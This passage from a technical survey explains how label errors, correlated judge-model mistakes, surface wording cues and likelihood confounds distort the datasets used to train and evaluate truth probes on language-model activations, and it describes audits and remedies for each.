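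For CommonClaim, this estimate treats the human labels as correct and uses only the sentences that both the humans and ChatGPT called true or false. ChatGPT's "true" class covers 43 points, of which 5 are false, so α is about 0.12. Its "false" class covers 12 points, of which 6 are true, so β is 0.5. The factor is about 0.38. A probe trained on these labels would still point the right way if the errors were random and there was enough data.

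Random errors matter because of that second condition. The averages of a finite sample are always slightly off, and wrong labels shrink the difference between the classes without shrinking that sampling noise. To get the same precision, a researcher needs roughly 1/(1 − α − β)² times as many statements, which is about 1.6 times as many with 10% errors in each class and nearly seven times as many with ChatGPT's labels for CommonClaim.

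Uneven errors also move the cut-off. If β is larger than α, the midpoint between the two averages shifts towards the true statements. In the two-number example, a clean probe puts the cut-off where the first number is 3, but ChatGPT's error rates move it to about 3.58. The new statement at (3.5, 5), which the clean probe classified as true, is now classified as false. AUROC would not reveal this problem, because the ranking is unchanged.

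No such exact result holds for logistic regression. Without a penalty on large weights, it can usually fit every label in a small training set, including the wrong ones.

### Clustered errors turn it

Mislabelled statements are often not typical of their class, contrary to the assumption in the derivation. In CommonClaim, for example, the false statements labelled "true" are likely to be familiar misconceptions, like the one about camels' humps.

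Suppose that a share α of the "true" class consists of misconceptions, and that their average activation vector differs from that of other false statements by d. If the "false" class has no errors, the direction becomes:

w′ = (1 − α)(μT − μF) + αd

The second term turns the probe towards whatever sets misconceptions apart. In the two-number example, suppose the second number rises with how familiar a claim sounds, and misconceptions at (1.5, 8) make up 20% of the "true" class. The direction changes from (3, 0) to (2.4, 1.2), and the cut-off is 9.6. The probe then classifies the misconceptions as true, since they score 13.2, and an unfamiliar true statement at (3.5, 0) as false, since it scores 8.4. A larger sample would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

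Chen and colleagues compared random and clustered label errors, though they fine-tuned a language model instead of training a probe. They trained the model, Mistral-7B, to detect answers that a supplied document did not support. In one version they flipped 15% of the training labels at random. In two others they replaced 15% with labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, so the errors fell on confusing items.

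When tested on clean labels, the model's accuracy was 72.7% after clean training and 73.2% after training with random flips, but 69.8% and 68.4% after training with the annotators' errors. These accuracies fit the derivation, but the F1 scores don't. F1, which combines the share of unsupported answers that the model caught with the share of its flags that were correct, fell by about 0.03 in all three versions with errors. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that clustered errors do significant harm and random ones don't, but in their results they report no significant difference.

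### Errors in the test labels

Random errors in the test labels lower a probe's measured score. If a probe's real accuracy is a, and a share e of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracy is:

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a probe is right 95% of the time and 5% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the probe's mistakes, it scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. The first term covers correct verdicts on correctly labelled statements, and the second covers wrong verdicts that match a wrong label. A perfect probe would score 95% on the same test. Anyone who knows the label error rate e can calculate the probe's true accuracy a from its measured accuracy m, using a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e).

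Label errors move AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor by which they shrink the difference of means. If the real AUROC is A, the measured value is 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5). A perfect probe tested against ChatGPT's CommonClaim labels would have a measured AUROC of only 0.69.

The accuracy formula fits Chen and colleagues' results well for three detectors, each made by prompting Claude Sonnet 3.5 in a different way. With 15% of the test labels flipped at random, the formula predicts accuracies of 67.4%, 66.7% and 65.3%, and Chen and colleagues measured 66.4%, 65.6% and 64.8%. Accuracy fell further than predicted for two detectors with adjustable cut-offs.

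Errors that a detector shares with its test labels inflate its measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues also had a commercial language model label the test answers, and its labels matched the human ones only 74.9% of the time. A version of Claude with three worked examples in its prompt scored 93.0% against the commercial model's labels but 73.8% against the human ones. The fine-tuned Mistral model, which presumably made different mistakes, scored lower on the commercial model's labels (68.5%) than on the human ones (72.7%). Claude's lead over Mistral was therefore 24.5 percentage points on the model-made labels but only 1.1 on the human ones.

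High accuracy on held-back data is not evidence that the labels are right. Casper and colleagues trained some text classifiers on the human CommonClaim labels and others on ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's labels were easier to predict, with the classifiers reproducing 63% of its "false" labels on held-back sentences but only 44% of the human ones. However, the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels were less useful in a search for prompts that would make GPT-3 write text the classifiers called false. They led the search to toxic text and strings resembling computer code, while those trained on human labels led it to claims about US politics of the kind that misinformation often targets. ChatGPT's errors may not be the whole explanation, since classifiers trained on a different set of human-checked claims, with no "neither" label, failed in much the same way.

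### Checks by people and by a second model

Reading every statement to check its label works well when the statements are short and simple, but less well when the material is long or technical. Chen and colleagues gave their 18 annotators two rounds of training, and each annotator was still right only about 77% of the time when comparing answers with source documents, some of which ran to tens of thousands of characters. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. For part of the dataset, Chen and colleagues therefore started with two annotators per sentence, added two more if the first two disagreed, and added another two if there was still no clear majority. This takes more work than discarding disputed items, but it keeps the difficult ones in the dataset.

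Having a second model check the labels costs much less than having a person do it, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a writer model mislabels 50 of 1,000 statements, a judge model mislabels about 50, and the researcher keeps only the statements on which the two agree. If their errors are independent, they will share only 2 or 3 mistakes, and the researcher will keep about 905 statements, with about 0.3% of them mislabeled.

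Now suppose the judge shares 25 of the writer's mistakes. The researcher keeps 950 statements, and 2.6% of them have the wrong label, almost ten times the previous rate. The two models also agree more often (95% instead of 90.5%), so a researcher who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the worse dataset.

Models do share errors to a large extent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly each pair of models' errors were correlated and converted the average, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

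effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so error rates should be much lower for plain facts. The correlation between the models' errors may not be lower, because a common misconception is the kind of mistake several models would pick up from similar training text.

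A judge from another developer is a somewhat better check than a copy of the same model, but it does not replace a source of facts outside the models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 for different models.

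### Checks against sources

Search gives a judge access to such a source, but it helps only if the judge reads the source. Five months after PayPal changed CEOs, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the company's CEO. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered that the claim was accurate, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. In Walters and colleagues' tests with fixed search results, the models gave an outdated answer 6.4% of the time when they opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when they cited a page they had opened.

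Judges accepted fewer outdated claims when the right page was in the prompt than when they had to find it in a list of results. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the page, and none when Walters and colleagues pasted the athlete's Wikipedia page into the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. A researcher who has a list of source pages can therefore avoid much of the risk by giving those pages to the judge.

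Citations also make errors easier to find. When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted those answers, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. Comparing each verdict with the page it cites would catch most of these errors and takes less time than researching the claim from scratch.

Judges that use search still make correlated errors. The claims that Luna wrongly accepted with its own search also misled the models using the fixed results 27% of the time, against 16% for other claims. Search does not always help, either. *WildSEEK* (2026) reports that turning on search did not meaningfully improve the factual accuracy of answers by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude. That study tested the models' own answers rather than their labels for statements written by others, but it suggests that search is most useful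 for facts the model doesn't already know.

Walters and colleagues divided their grading well between models and people. Code settled the clear cases. A model from a family they were not testing handled many of the rest, but it could only approve citations, and it had to support each finding with an exact quotation that code could find on the page. People made every other decision. In a blind check of the model's approvals, a person agreed with 181 of 194.

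### A generation loop with a person at the end

Some projects build the checks into the writing process. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a loop of this kind that produced yes/no questions for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. People wrote a few questions and a short description for each persona. Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed more questions, and three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each one twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona.

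Llama 3.3 70B then judged each pair of answers, accepting it only if the assistant answered correctly and the persona clearly asserted the opposite. A question stayed in the set only if all three models' answers passed. Opus studied the failures, suggested new topics and questions, and could revise the persona's description, but could not add instructions on how to answer. The loop stopped at 100 accepted questions with a balance of yes and no answers, or after ten rounds without improvement.

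The first author, Maximilian von Klinski, then read every remaining question, verified the correct answer and checked the models' responses. This review, together with some balancing of yes and no answers, cut the set by about 9%, from 1,630 questions to 1,486. Because some of the cuts were for balance, the error rate after the automatic checks was probably somewhat lower than 9%. The problems were unevenly spread. None of the Ptolemaic astronomer's 110 questions were dropped, but 27 of the phrenologist's 145 were. Relying on the automatic checks alone could therefore have left clustered errors in the data.

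The final reading is the most valuable check on the labels, because the earlier checks are not independent of each other. Llama judged its own answers along with those of the two Gemma models. If all three models and Opus made the same mistake, the question would have passed every automatic check with the wrong label.

The loop also removes hard questions, because it excludes any question that one of the three models answers incorrectly even once. That suited the project's aim, which was to test whether a probe can detect when a model's output contradicts the model's own knowledge. In a general test of truth probes, the same filter would inflate the score.

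A filter based on one judge has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are hard, and the judge disputes half of the hard ones but only 1% of the rest. Dropping every disputed statement cuts the share of hard ones from 10% to about 5%. The remaining hard statements include those that the writer and the judge both got wrong. Sending disputed statements to a person instead of deleting them keeps the hard ones in the dataset, but it doesn't catch these shared errors.

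### Random audits

A researcher can estimate how many errors are left by having someone carefully check a random sample of the finished dataset against reliable sources. If a share p of all labels are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 100 random statements is (1 − p)^100. This is 5% when p is about 3%, so the error rate could still be about 3% even if a sample of 100 has no errors. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the sample size, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 statements without an error.

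The limits are looser for parts of the dataset. If the 100 statements are split evenly between "true" and "false", each class has a sample of 50 and a limit of nearly 6%. A random sample of 100 from Natarajan and colleagues' 2,000 statements would contain only about ten hedged claims. Even if all ten labels were correct, up to 26% of the labels on hedged claims could be wrong. Since clustered errors do the most harm, it makes sense to sample more statements from the categories where they are most likely.

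## How wording can give away which statements are false

Even when every label is correct, the wording of the statements can reveal the labels. A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as greater length or the word "always", that is more common in one class than the other. A probe that relies on such cues will still score well on held-out statements from the same dataset, because they contain the same cues, but it may fail on other text.

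### How cues get into generated statements

A writer model that edits a true statement to make it false tends to add certain kinds of words. The simplest edit is to insert "not". Another is to swap a word for its opposite, as ChatGPT did when it changed "cloudy" to "clear". Some statements can only be made false with an absolute word. To contradict "Some birds cannot fly", the model has to write something like "All birds can fly", because a milder version would also be true. Words like "all", "always", "never" and "only" can therefore become more common among the false statements.

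True and false statements can also differ in length and detail. A correct answer may be a single name, whereas a model asked for a convincing wrong answer may add an explanation. If the researcher requests true and false statements separately, the model may use a different sentence pattern for each.

Even a weak cue helps a classifier. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and "always" or "only" appears in 30% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. A rule that calls a statement false if it contains either word, and true otherwise, correctly labels 30% of the false statements and 95% of the true ones, so its accuracy is 62.5%. With three independent cues of this strength, a rule that calls a statement false if it contains any of them is about 76% accurate. With five cues, it is about 80% accurate, close to the best average that Azaria and Mitchell's probes reached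 on the harder test of a new topic.

### Classifiers that use only the text

Researchers can check for cues in the wording with a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses only the words of each statement, not the reader model's activations. They train it on the same labels as the probe and test it on the same held-out statements. If the baseline scores 80%, a probe that scores 82% is weak evidence about what the model represents internally.

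The simplest baselines use a few measurements, such as length or the number of negations. A bag-of-words classifier counts every word and ignores the order. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) also gives more weight to rarer words, typically by multiplying each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of statements and n is the number that contain the word. In a set of 1,000 statements, "the" might appear in 900 and get a weight of 0.11, while "always" might appear in 50 and get 3.0. Some classifiers also count n-grams (short runs of words or letters), which preserve a little of the order.

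A classifier can also learn from sentence embeddings, which are vectors that another language model produces from each statement. This lets it detect that two sentences have similar meanings even if they share few words. But the embedding model has learned facts from its own training text, so a high score might reflect that knowledge rather than a flaw in the wording.

Garg uses the baseline as the bottom of a scale:

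share recovered = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the best possible score, usually 100%. If a text-only classifier scores 62% and a probe scores 70%, the probe has recovered 8 of the 38 available points, or 21%. This share becomes unstable when the text-only score is close to the ceiling. In one of Garg's examples, the text-only classifier scored 97% and a probe scored 93%, giving a share of about −1.2.

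### Audits of model-written answers

The strongest documented cues are in benchmarks for hallucination detectors, which are meant to catch a model making things up. Like some probe datasets, many of these benchmarks pair correct text with text that a model wrote to be false, though most of the benchmarks are not training sets for truth probes.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited 14 benchmarks using only six features of each answer. Two concern negation, and the others are the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and how varied the vocabulary is. They trained a logistic regression on these features, without the question, and tested it on held-out answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, mainly because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

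On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, the six features reached 0.821. Length explains less of this result, because word count alone reached 0.710. MedHallu's correct answers are conclusions from an existing medical dataset, and a model wrote only the hallucinated ones. HaluEval has the same split, with correct answers from an existing question set. The classifier may therefore be detecting who wrote an answer as much as whether it is true.

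People's writing contains cues too. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of human-written answers to questions about common misconceptions, the six features reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%. Most of this came from the two negation features, and without them the AUROC fell to 0.592. Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often the right response to a question about a misconception. The cue comes from the subject matter, but a probe trained on these answers could still learn to treat negative answers as true.

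Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report similar scores for a different baseline, with an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.71 on MedHallu. These figures are weaker evidence of surface cues, because the baseline uses the correct answer and a true surface cue would work without it. They define the baseline as the TF-IDF similarity between the hallucinated answer and the correct one. As printed, the formula gives one number per pair, which could not tell the two answers apart, so they presumably compared each answer with the correct one, in which case a correct answer matches itself perfectly. Their concern is still reasonable, because in their tests on these benchmarks the prompt contains both answers, so the reader model is given the correct answer too.

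The same baseline scored at chance on HaluBench, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat it as free of the problem. Two supervised probes, one based on Azaria and Mitchell's, scored about 0.91 on it. But Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples are copied word for word from HaluEval, and on those examples their six features reached an AUROC of 0.971. TF-IDF similarity largely ignores answer length, so it could easily miss this cue. If the 500 HaluBench examples used in *PARALLAX* are a random sample, about two-thirds of them come from HaluEval, and the probes' high scores may be due in large part to answer length. On the other benchmark that Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider clean, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

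Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that classifiers using only text did nearly as well as probes on activations at a related problem, detecting sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth. GPT-5-mini wrote conversations in which an assistant disagrees with a user and the user pushes back. One of two smaller models then wrote the assistant's next reply, and GPT-5 labelled each reply by whether the assistant gave in. A TF-IDF text classifier reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, and the probes reached 0.91 to 0.98. For Gemma-3-12B's replies about facts, the gap was only 0.01.

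In this case, though, the wording is partly the behaviour itself. A reply that begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" is giving in, so a classifier that learns this phrase is using the reply's content. A high text-only score can therefore come from a flaw in the data or from a property that is visible in the words.

Generated text also carries the style of the model that wrote it. Garg examined conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users of a given age, gender or social class. A text-only classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations identified gender correctly in 95% of held-out GPT-3.5 conversations, but in only 76% of Llama-2-Chat's. Garg takes such drops as evidence that the classifier relies partly on the writer model's style. Style explains very little of the drop for gender, because a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations was right only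 77% of the time. Age provides better evidence, because the classifier trained on GPT-3.5 scored 88% on Llama-2-Chat's conversations, while the one trained on Llama-2-Chat scored 93%.

### Audits of truth-probe data

Garg also ran text-only classifiers based on word and letter n-grams on eleven of Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets. On the template sentences about cities, where Marks and Tegmark had balanced the countries, accuracy was 46%, which is consistent with guessing. It was 53% on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies.

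At the other extreme, the classifiers scored 99% and 97% on two sets of sentences that compare numbers. Each sentence in the first set states that one number is larger than another. The sentence is usually true when the first number is large, so a classifier can do well by learning roughly how big each number word is. This is close to how a person would check the sentence, and here too the text classifier uses content. A high probe score on these sets still isn't evidence that the probe detects truth in general, because a few word weights can produce the same score.

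CommonClaim is the only one of the eleven datasets that a language model wrote. Text alone predicted its labels 62% of the time (95% confidence interval: 59% to 65%). Nobody asked GPT-3 to write false statements, so the cue can't come from such an instruction. It might come from subject matter. For example, if most sentences about ghosts are false, the word "ghost" helps predict the label.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell compared their probe with a text-only baseline on ChatGPT's scientific facts, which Garg did not test. They trained one neural network on OPT-6.7b's activations and another of the same kind on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model. The BERT classifier scored 53.0%, and the probe on the best OPT layer scored 68.7%.

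This test does not show that the scientific facts are safe to train on, because both classifiers had trained only on the five topics built from templates. They never saw ChatGPT's "opposites" in training, so they could not have learned how ChatGPT words a falsehood. The test does support the OPT probe, whose 68.7% can't come from ChatGPT's wording habits either.

To find that out, a researcher would have to train a text-only classifier on some of the facts and test it on the rest, keeping each fact and its opposite in the same set. If they are split up, the classifier may score below 50% even if there are cues, because a test statement can share most of its words with a training statement that has the opposite label.

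### Whether a probe uses the cue

A strong text-only baseline shows that the text contains a cue, but the probe may not use it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, made the same distinction for classifiers that try to tell human writing from a model's. In some collections of scientific abstracts, the human texts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while most of the generated ones had fewer breaks. Four formatting features alone separated the two with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

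To see which detectors relied on formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave the machine-written abstracts the human layout without changing a word. As a control, they made the same kind of edit using the machine layout. After subtracting the control's effect, they found that the human layout reversed 42% to 58% of one popular detector's correct decisions, depending on the collection. Another detector's scores barely changed on average. Some models can't use this cue, because their tokenizers discard extra spaces and line breaks.

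A researcher could test a truth probe in much the same way, by removing "always" from a false statement that stays false without it, or adding a harmless phrase to a short true one, and checking whether the probe's score changes. The edit must not change whether the statement is true, which can be hard to guarantee.

Another test reverses the cue. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 pairs of true and false answers in which the false answer has features typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. The false answer is longer, hedges more and opens with a negation, while the true answer is a plain positive statement. A second model and then a person checked the answers. Namjoo and colleagues also had the writer model produce 131 natural pairs, telling it not to shape the style either way.

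They then trained logistic regressions on vectors from nine language and embedding models, much as one would train a truth probe. Each was trained once on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs and once on 476 pairs chosen to remove the cues. The classifiers had to pick the true answer in each new pair, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Reversed pairs, full training set | Reversed pairs, cleaned training set | Natural pairs, full training set | Natural pairs, cleaned training set |
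|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |

With the full training set, the Llama classifier chose the false answer in almost three-quarters of the reversed pairs. The smaller size of the cleaned set doesn't explain the improvement, because training on random sets of 476 pairs gave an average of 24.2%. These results are good evidence that a classifier on a model's activations can follow surface cues. But the extent varied a lot, and the two Qwen classifiers in the table stayed above 50% with either training set. All nine classifiers were also fairly weak, scoring 53% to 68% on the natural pairs after full training, so a probe that picks up a stronger signal of truth might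 depend less on style.

Marks and Tegmark's number sentences provide a similar test. The pattern a classifier learns from "larger than" sentences is reversed in "smaller than" sentences, and Garg's text-only classifier got every "smaller than" sentence wrong. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe scored 7% with LLaMA-2-13B and 55% with the 70B model. The 13B probe had clearly learned something other than truth, but not necessarily the wording, since a probe that detects whether the first number is bigger would fail in the same way.

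There is also evidence that probes can learn more than the cues in their training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples but at first relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it write matched pairs of high- and low-stakes messages, then removed examples with the most telling words. They report that a bag-of-words classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, but don't make clear whether this was before or after the removals. "Crisis" and "emergency" were among the words that predicted high stakes, and "delightful" and "whiskers" were among those that predicted low stakes.

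A probe that had learned only such words should do badly on other text. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on six outside datasets, including medical records and social media posts, where it had an average AUROC of about 0.92. The best classifier based on word statistics did much worse. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that predict what capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got the targeted property right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on n-grams and sentence embeddings.

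These results show that the probes use more than the exact words in their training data, but they don't rule out that the probes rely on broader features of the wording. A TF-IDF classifier that has learned to use "crisis" can't use "catastrophe" if that word wasn't in its training data, whereas a language model's activations for the two words are probably similar. A probe could therefore learn to detect alarming language in general and easily outperform TF-IDF. Similarly, a probe trained to detect truth might respond to exaggeration instead.

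A low text-only score doesn't prove that the wording is free of cues either. The HaluBench case shows that a baseline can miss a cue by measuring the wrong thing. Simple classifiers also miss cues that depend on a combination of features, and a probe might find those.

### Removing the cues

The most natural remedy is to write minimal pairs, in which the true and false statements differ only in the words that change the truth value. Any pairing by subject removes topic as a cue. Minimal pairs also remove style, and they remove length if the replacement is about as long as the original. But the changed words can still be a cue. If the writer model makes every false statement by adding "not", a classifier can label every statement correctly by looking for "not".

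In the extreme case, a probe is built from a single pair of answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes one that earlier researchers built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". With only this pair, comparing the two activation vectors cannot separate honesty from any other difference between "yes" and "no".

Adding negated versions of both true and false statements removes the simplest cue, the word "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" are true, while "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in Japan" are false, so "not" is equally common in both classes. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites, and again tested the resulting directions by adding them to a model's activations. Including the opposites helped for cities but not for number comparisons. However, training on both kinds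 of number comparison made probes more accurate on Spanish–English translations. They found this surprising and had no explanation.

Researchers can also balance the words across true and false statements. For example, in "Paris is in France", "Tokyo is in Japan", "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France", each city and each country appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one. A linear bag-of-words classifier adds up one weight per word, so its average score is the same for both classes, whatever the weights. Ravfogel and colleagues had even more control in their artificial data, where they drew false attributes at random from one fixed list.

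A writer model can still supply a list of true facts in a fixed form, and a short program can then swap their endings to make false ones. This works best for facts with interchangeable parts, such as capitals or inventors. Swapping the endings of freer sentences would produce nonsense. The swapped sentences also need checking because some may still be true, for example when a person has lived in two countries.

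Matching length is easier but achieves less. Baez and colleagues repeatedly removed the longest and shortest examples until the average length was the same in both classes, and their text-only classifier still reached 0.84 to 0.97. Length itself can still reveal the label when the averages are equal. If every true statement has 10 words, and half the false ones have 5 and half have 15, both averages are 10 but length reveals every label. Matching the whole distribution of lengths avoids this.

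Another option is to have one model rewrite both classes in the same style, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4. The model may correct a false statement or introduce a mistake into a true one, so someone has to check the labels again. Standardising the formatting with code is safer, but it removes only formatting cues. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this, a classifier based on surface features scored much lower on the three collections with the line-break cue, but almost as high as before on the other seven. In most of those seven, the two classes were still easy to separate by vocabulary.

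Removing the most predictable items needs no rewriting. Namjoo and colleagues' method, Audit-Prune, fits a classifier to the six surface features and scores each true–false pair by how much it reinforces the overall pattern:

score = Σ |weight of feature| × |gap between the two answers on that feature|

The method measures the gaps in standard deviations and sums only those that run in the same direction as in the dataset as a whole. If true answers generally contain more negations, a pair whose true answer has two and whose false answer has none gets a high score. Negation adds nothing to the score of a pair with the opposite pattern. The method removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is at or below a chosen limit. It then puts back any pairs that don't raise the AUROC above the limit.

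With a limit of 0.53, this kept 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs and reduced the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528. An older method, AFLite, removes the pairs that classifiers on sentence embeddings find easiest to predict. At the same dataset size, it left an AUROC of 0.603 on the six features. On truth data, AFLite may also discard pairs because the facts are well known, not because the wording gives them away, since sentence embeddings encode some knowledge of the world.

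Audit-Prune removes only the cues that someone thought to measure. It discarded 40% of the data, and some of the discarded pairs may have been good ones whose true answer was negative because the question called for a negative answer. Namjoo and colleagues also warn that using more features could make the method overfit. Checking the cleaned data with a different text-only classifier, such as one based on TF-IDF, would show whether other cues remain.

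Tests with reversed cues have a similar limit, because researchers can only reverse cues they already know about. The tests also require new statements with reliable labels. Even so, 131 pairs were enough to expose the Llama classifier, which had looked reasonable on natural text, and a person can check all of them.

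## When a probe follows likelihood, familiarity or obedience instead of truth

A confound is any property other than truth that correlates with truth in the training data. Some confounds depend on how a statement relates to the reader model rather than on its wording. The statement may be more or less probable to the model, resemble the model's training text, or follow or violate an instruction earlier in the prompt. A text-only baseline uses only the statement's words, so it can easily miss all three, but the model's activations may well reflect them.

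### How probable the statement is

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole statement, and the logarithm of the result is the statement's log-likelihood. Long statements have lower log-likelihoods simply because they have more tokens. Perplexity corrects for this:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the earlier tokens))

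Here N is the number of tokens. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means more probable text.

True statements tend to be more probable than false ones, because people write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan". *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposed detecting false claims by their lower probability after showing the model relevant evidence, on the reasoning that the evidence would share more words with a true claim.

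Model-written data might widen the gap in likelihood between true and false statements. A writer model asked for well-known facts will probably produce the most common ones in common phrasing, and a reader model trained on similar text should assign them high probability. To produce a falsehood, the writer model has to depart from the usual patterns in its training text, and the result can be odd. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for hallucination detection, makes the related point that deliberate errors reflect the procedure used to create them.

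This is a hypothesis, and the evidence that model-written text is especially probable is mixed. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that machine-written text had an average perplexity of 30.2 under GPT-2, an early language model, compared with 40.0 for human text. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) compares the perplexity of Llama's own text with that of other writers' text. On one set of news texts, the median ratio was 0.53 against human text and 0.81 against GPT-4's, so GPT-4's text was probably more predictable to Llama than human text was. On another set, the ratios were 0.91 and 0.59, which suggests the opposite. Neither study compared true statements with false ones.

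*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* provides the closest direct measurement. Each of its persona questions has an honest answer and a false one given in character. The average log-likelihood was −1.68 for the honest answers and −3.35 for the false ones, and the honest answer was more probable in 83% of pairs. However, the false answers came from a model playing a role, and a writer model asked for a list of false statements might produce more or less probable ones.

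Researchers can reduce the gap by choosing more probable falsehoods. For the template sentences in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, Servedio and colleagues insert every alternative value into the template and use the reader model to compute each sentence's perplexity. They then pick a false sentence at random, weighting each candidate by e^(−s), where s is its normalised perplexity. Three candidates with s values of 0, 0.5 and 1 would have about a 51%, 31% and 19% chance of being chosen. If s always lies between 0 and 1, the method favours plausible sentences only mildly, because the most plausible candidate is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the least plausible.

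### Negated statements reverse the link

Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for plain sentences about cities and 0.95 for plain Spanish–English translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. The negative correlations arise because the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that answer makes the sentence false.

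A probe that followed probability would therefore do badly on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark built such a probe on purpose. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 texts that were not factual statements, and ended each with either the most probable token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained on this data could learn about probability but not truth. It was accurate on the plain translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so the models' activations must carry some information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

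The results of changing the activations are harder to interpret. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference-of-means direction from the probability data moved the model's output for false statements 70% of the way to its output for true ones, close to the 77% for the city direction. In the 70B model, the probability direction had a larger effect than the city direction (68% against 58%). Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because all of these tests used plain translation sentences, where truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated. Repeating the test on negated sentences would help settle this.

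What a probe follows also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues looked for two directions in the activations, one that separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated, and one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more. This fits their finding that early-layer probes trained on sentences without negation rank false negated statements above true ones.

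True statements containing "not" can show whether a probe follows truth rather than likelihood, but only if the dataset has enough of them. If the model that writes the statements uses "not" mainly to make them false, the dataset will contain few true statements that are improbable.

### Familiar form and familiar associations

Probability is also a rough measure of how familiar a text is. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues tested whether models still separate true from false statements when the text looks less like their training data. They added typos or stray punctuation, put sentences in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed their true/false labels.

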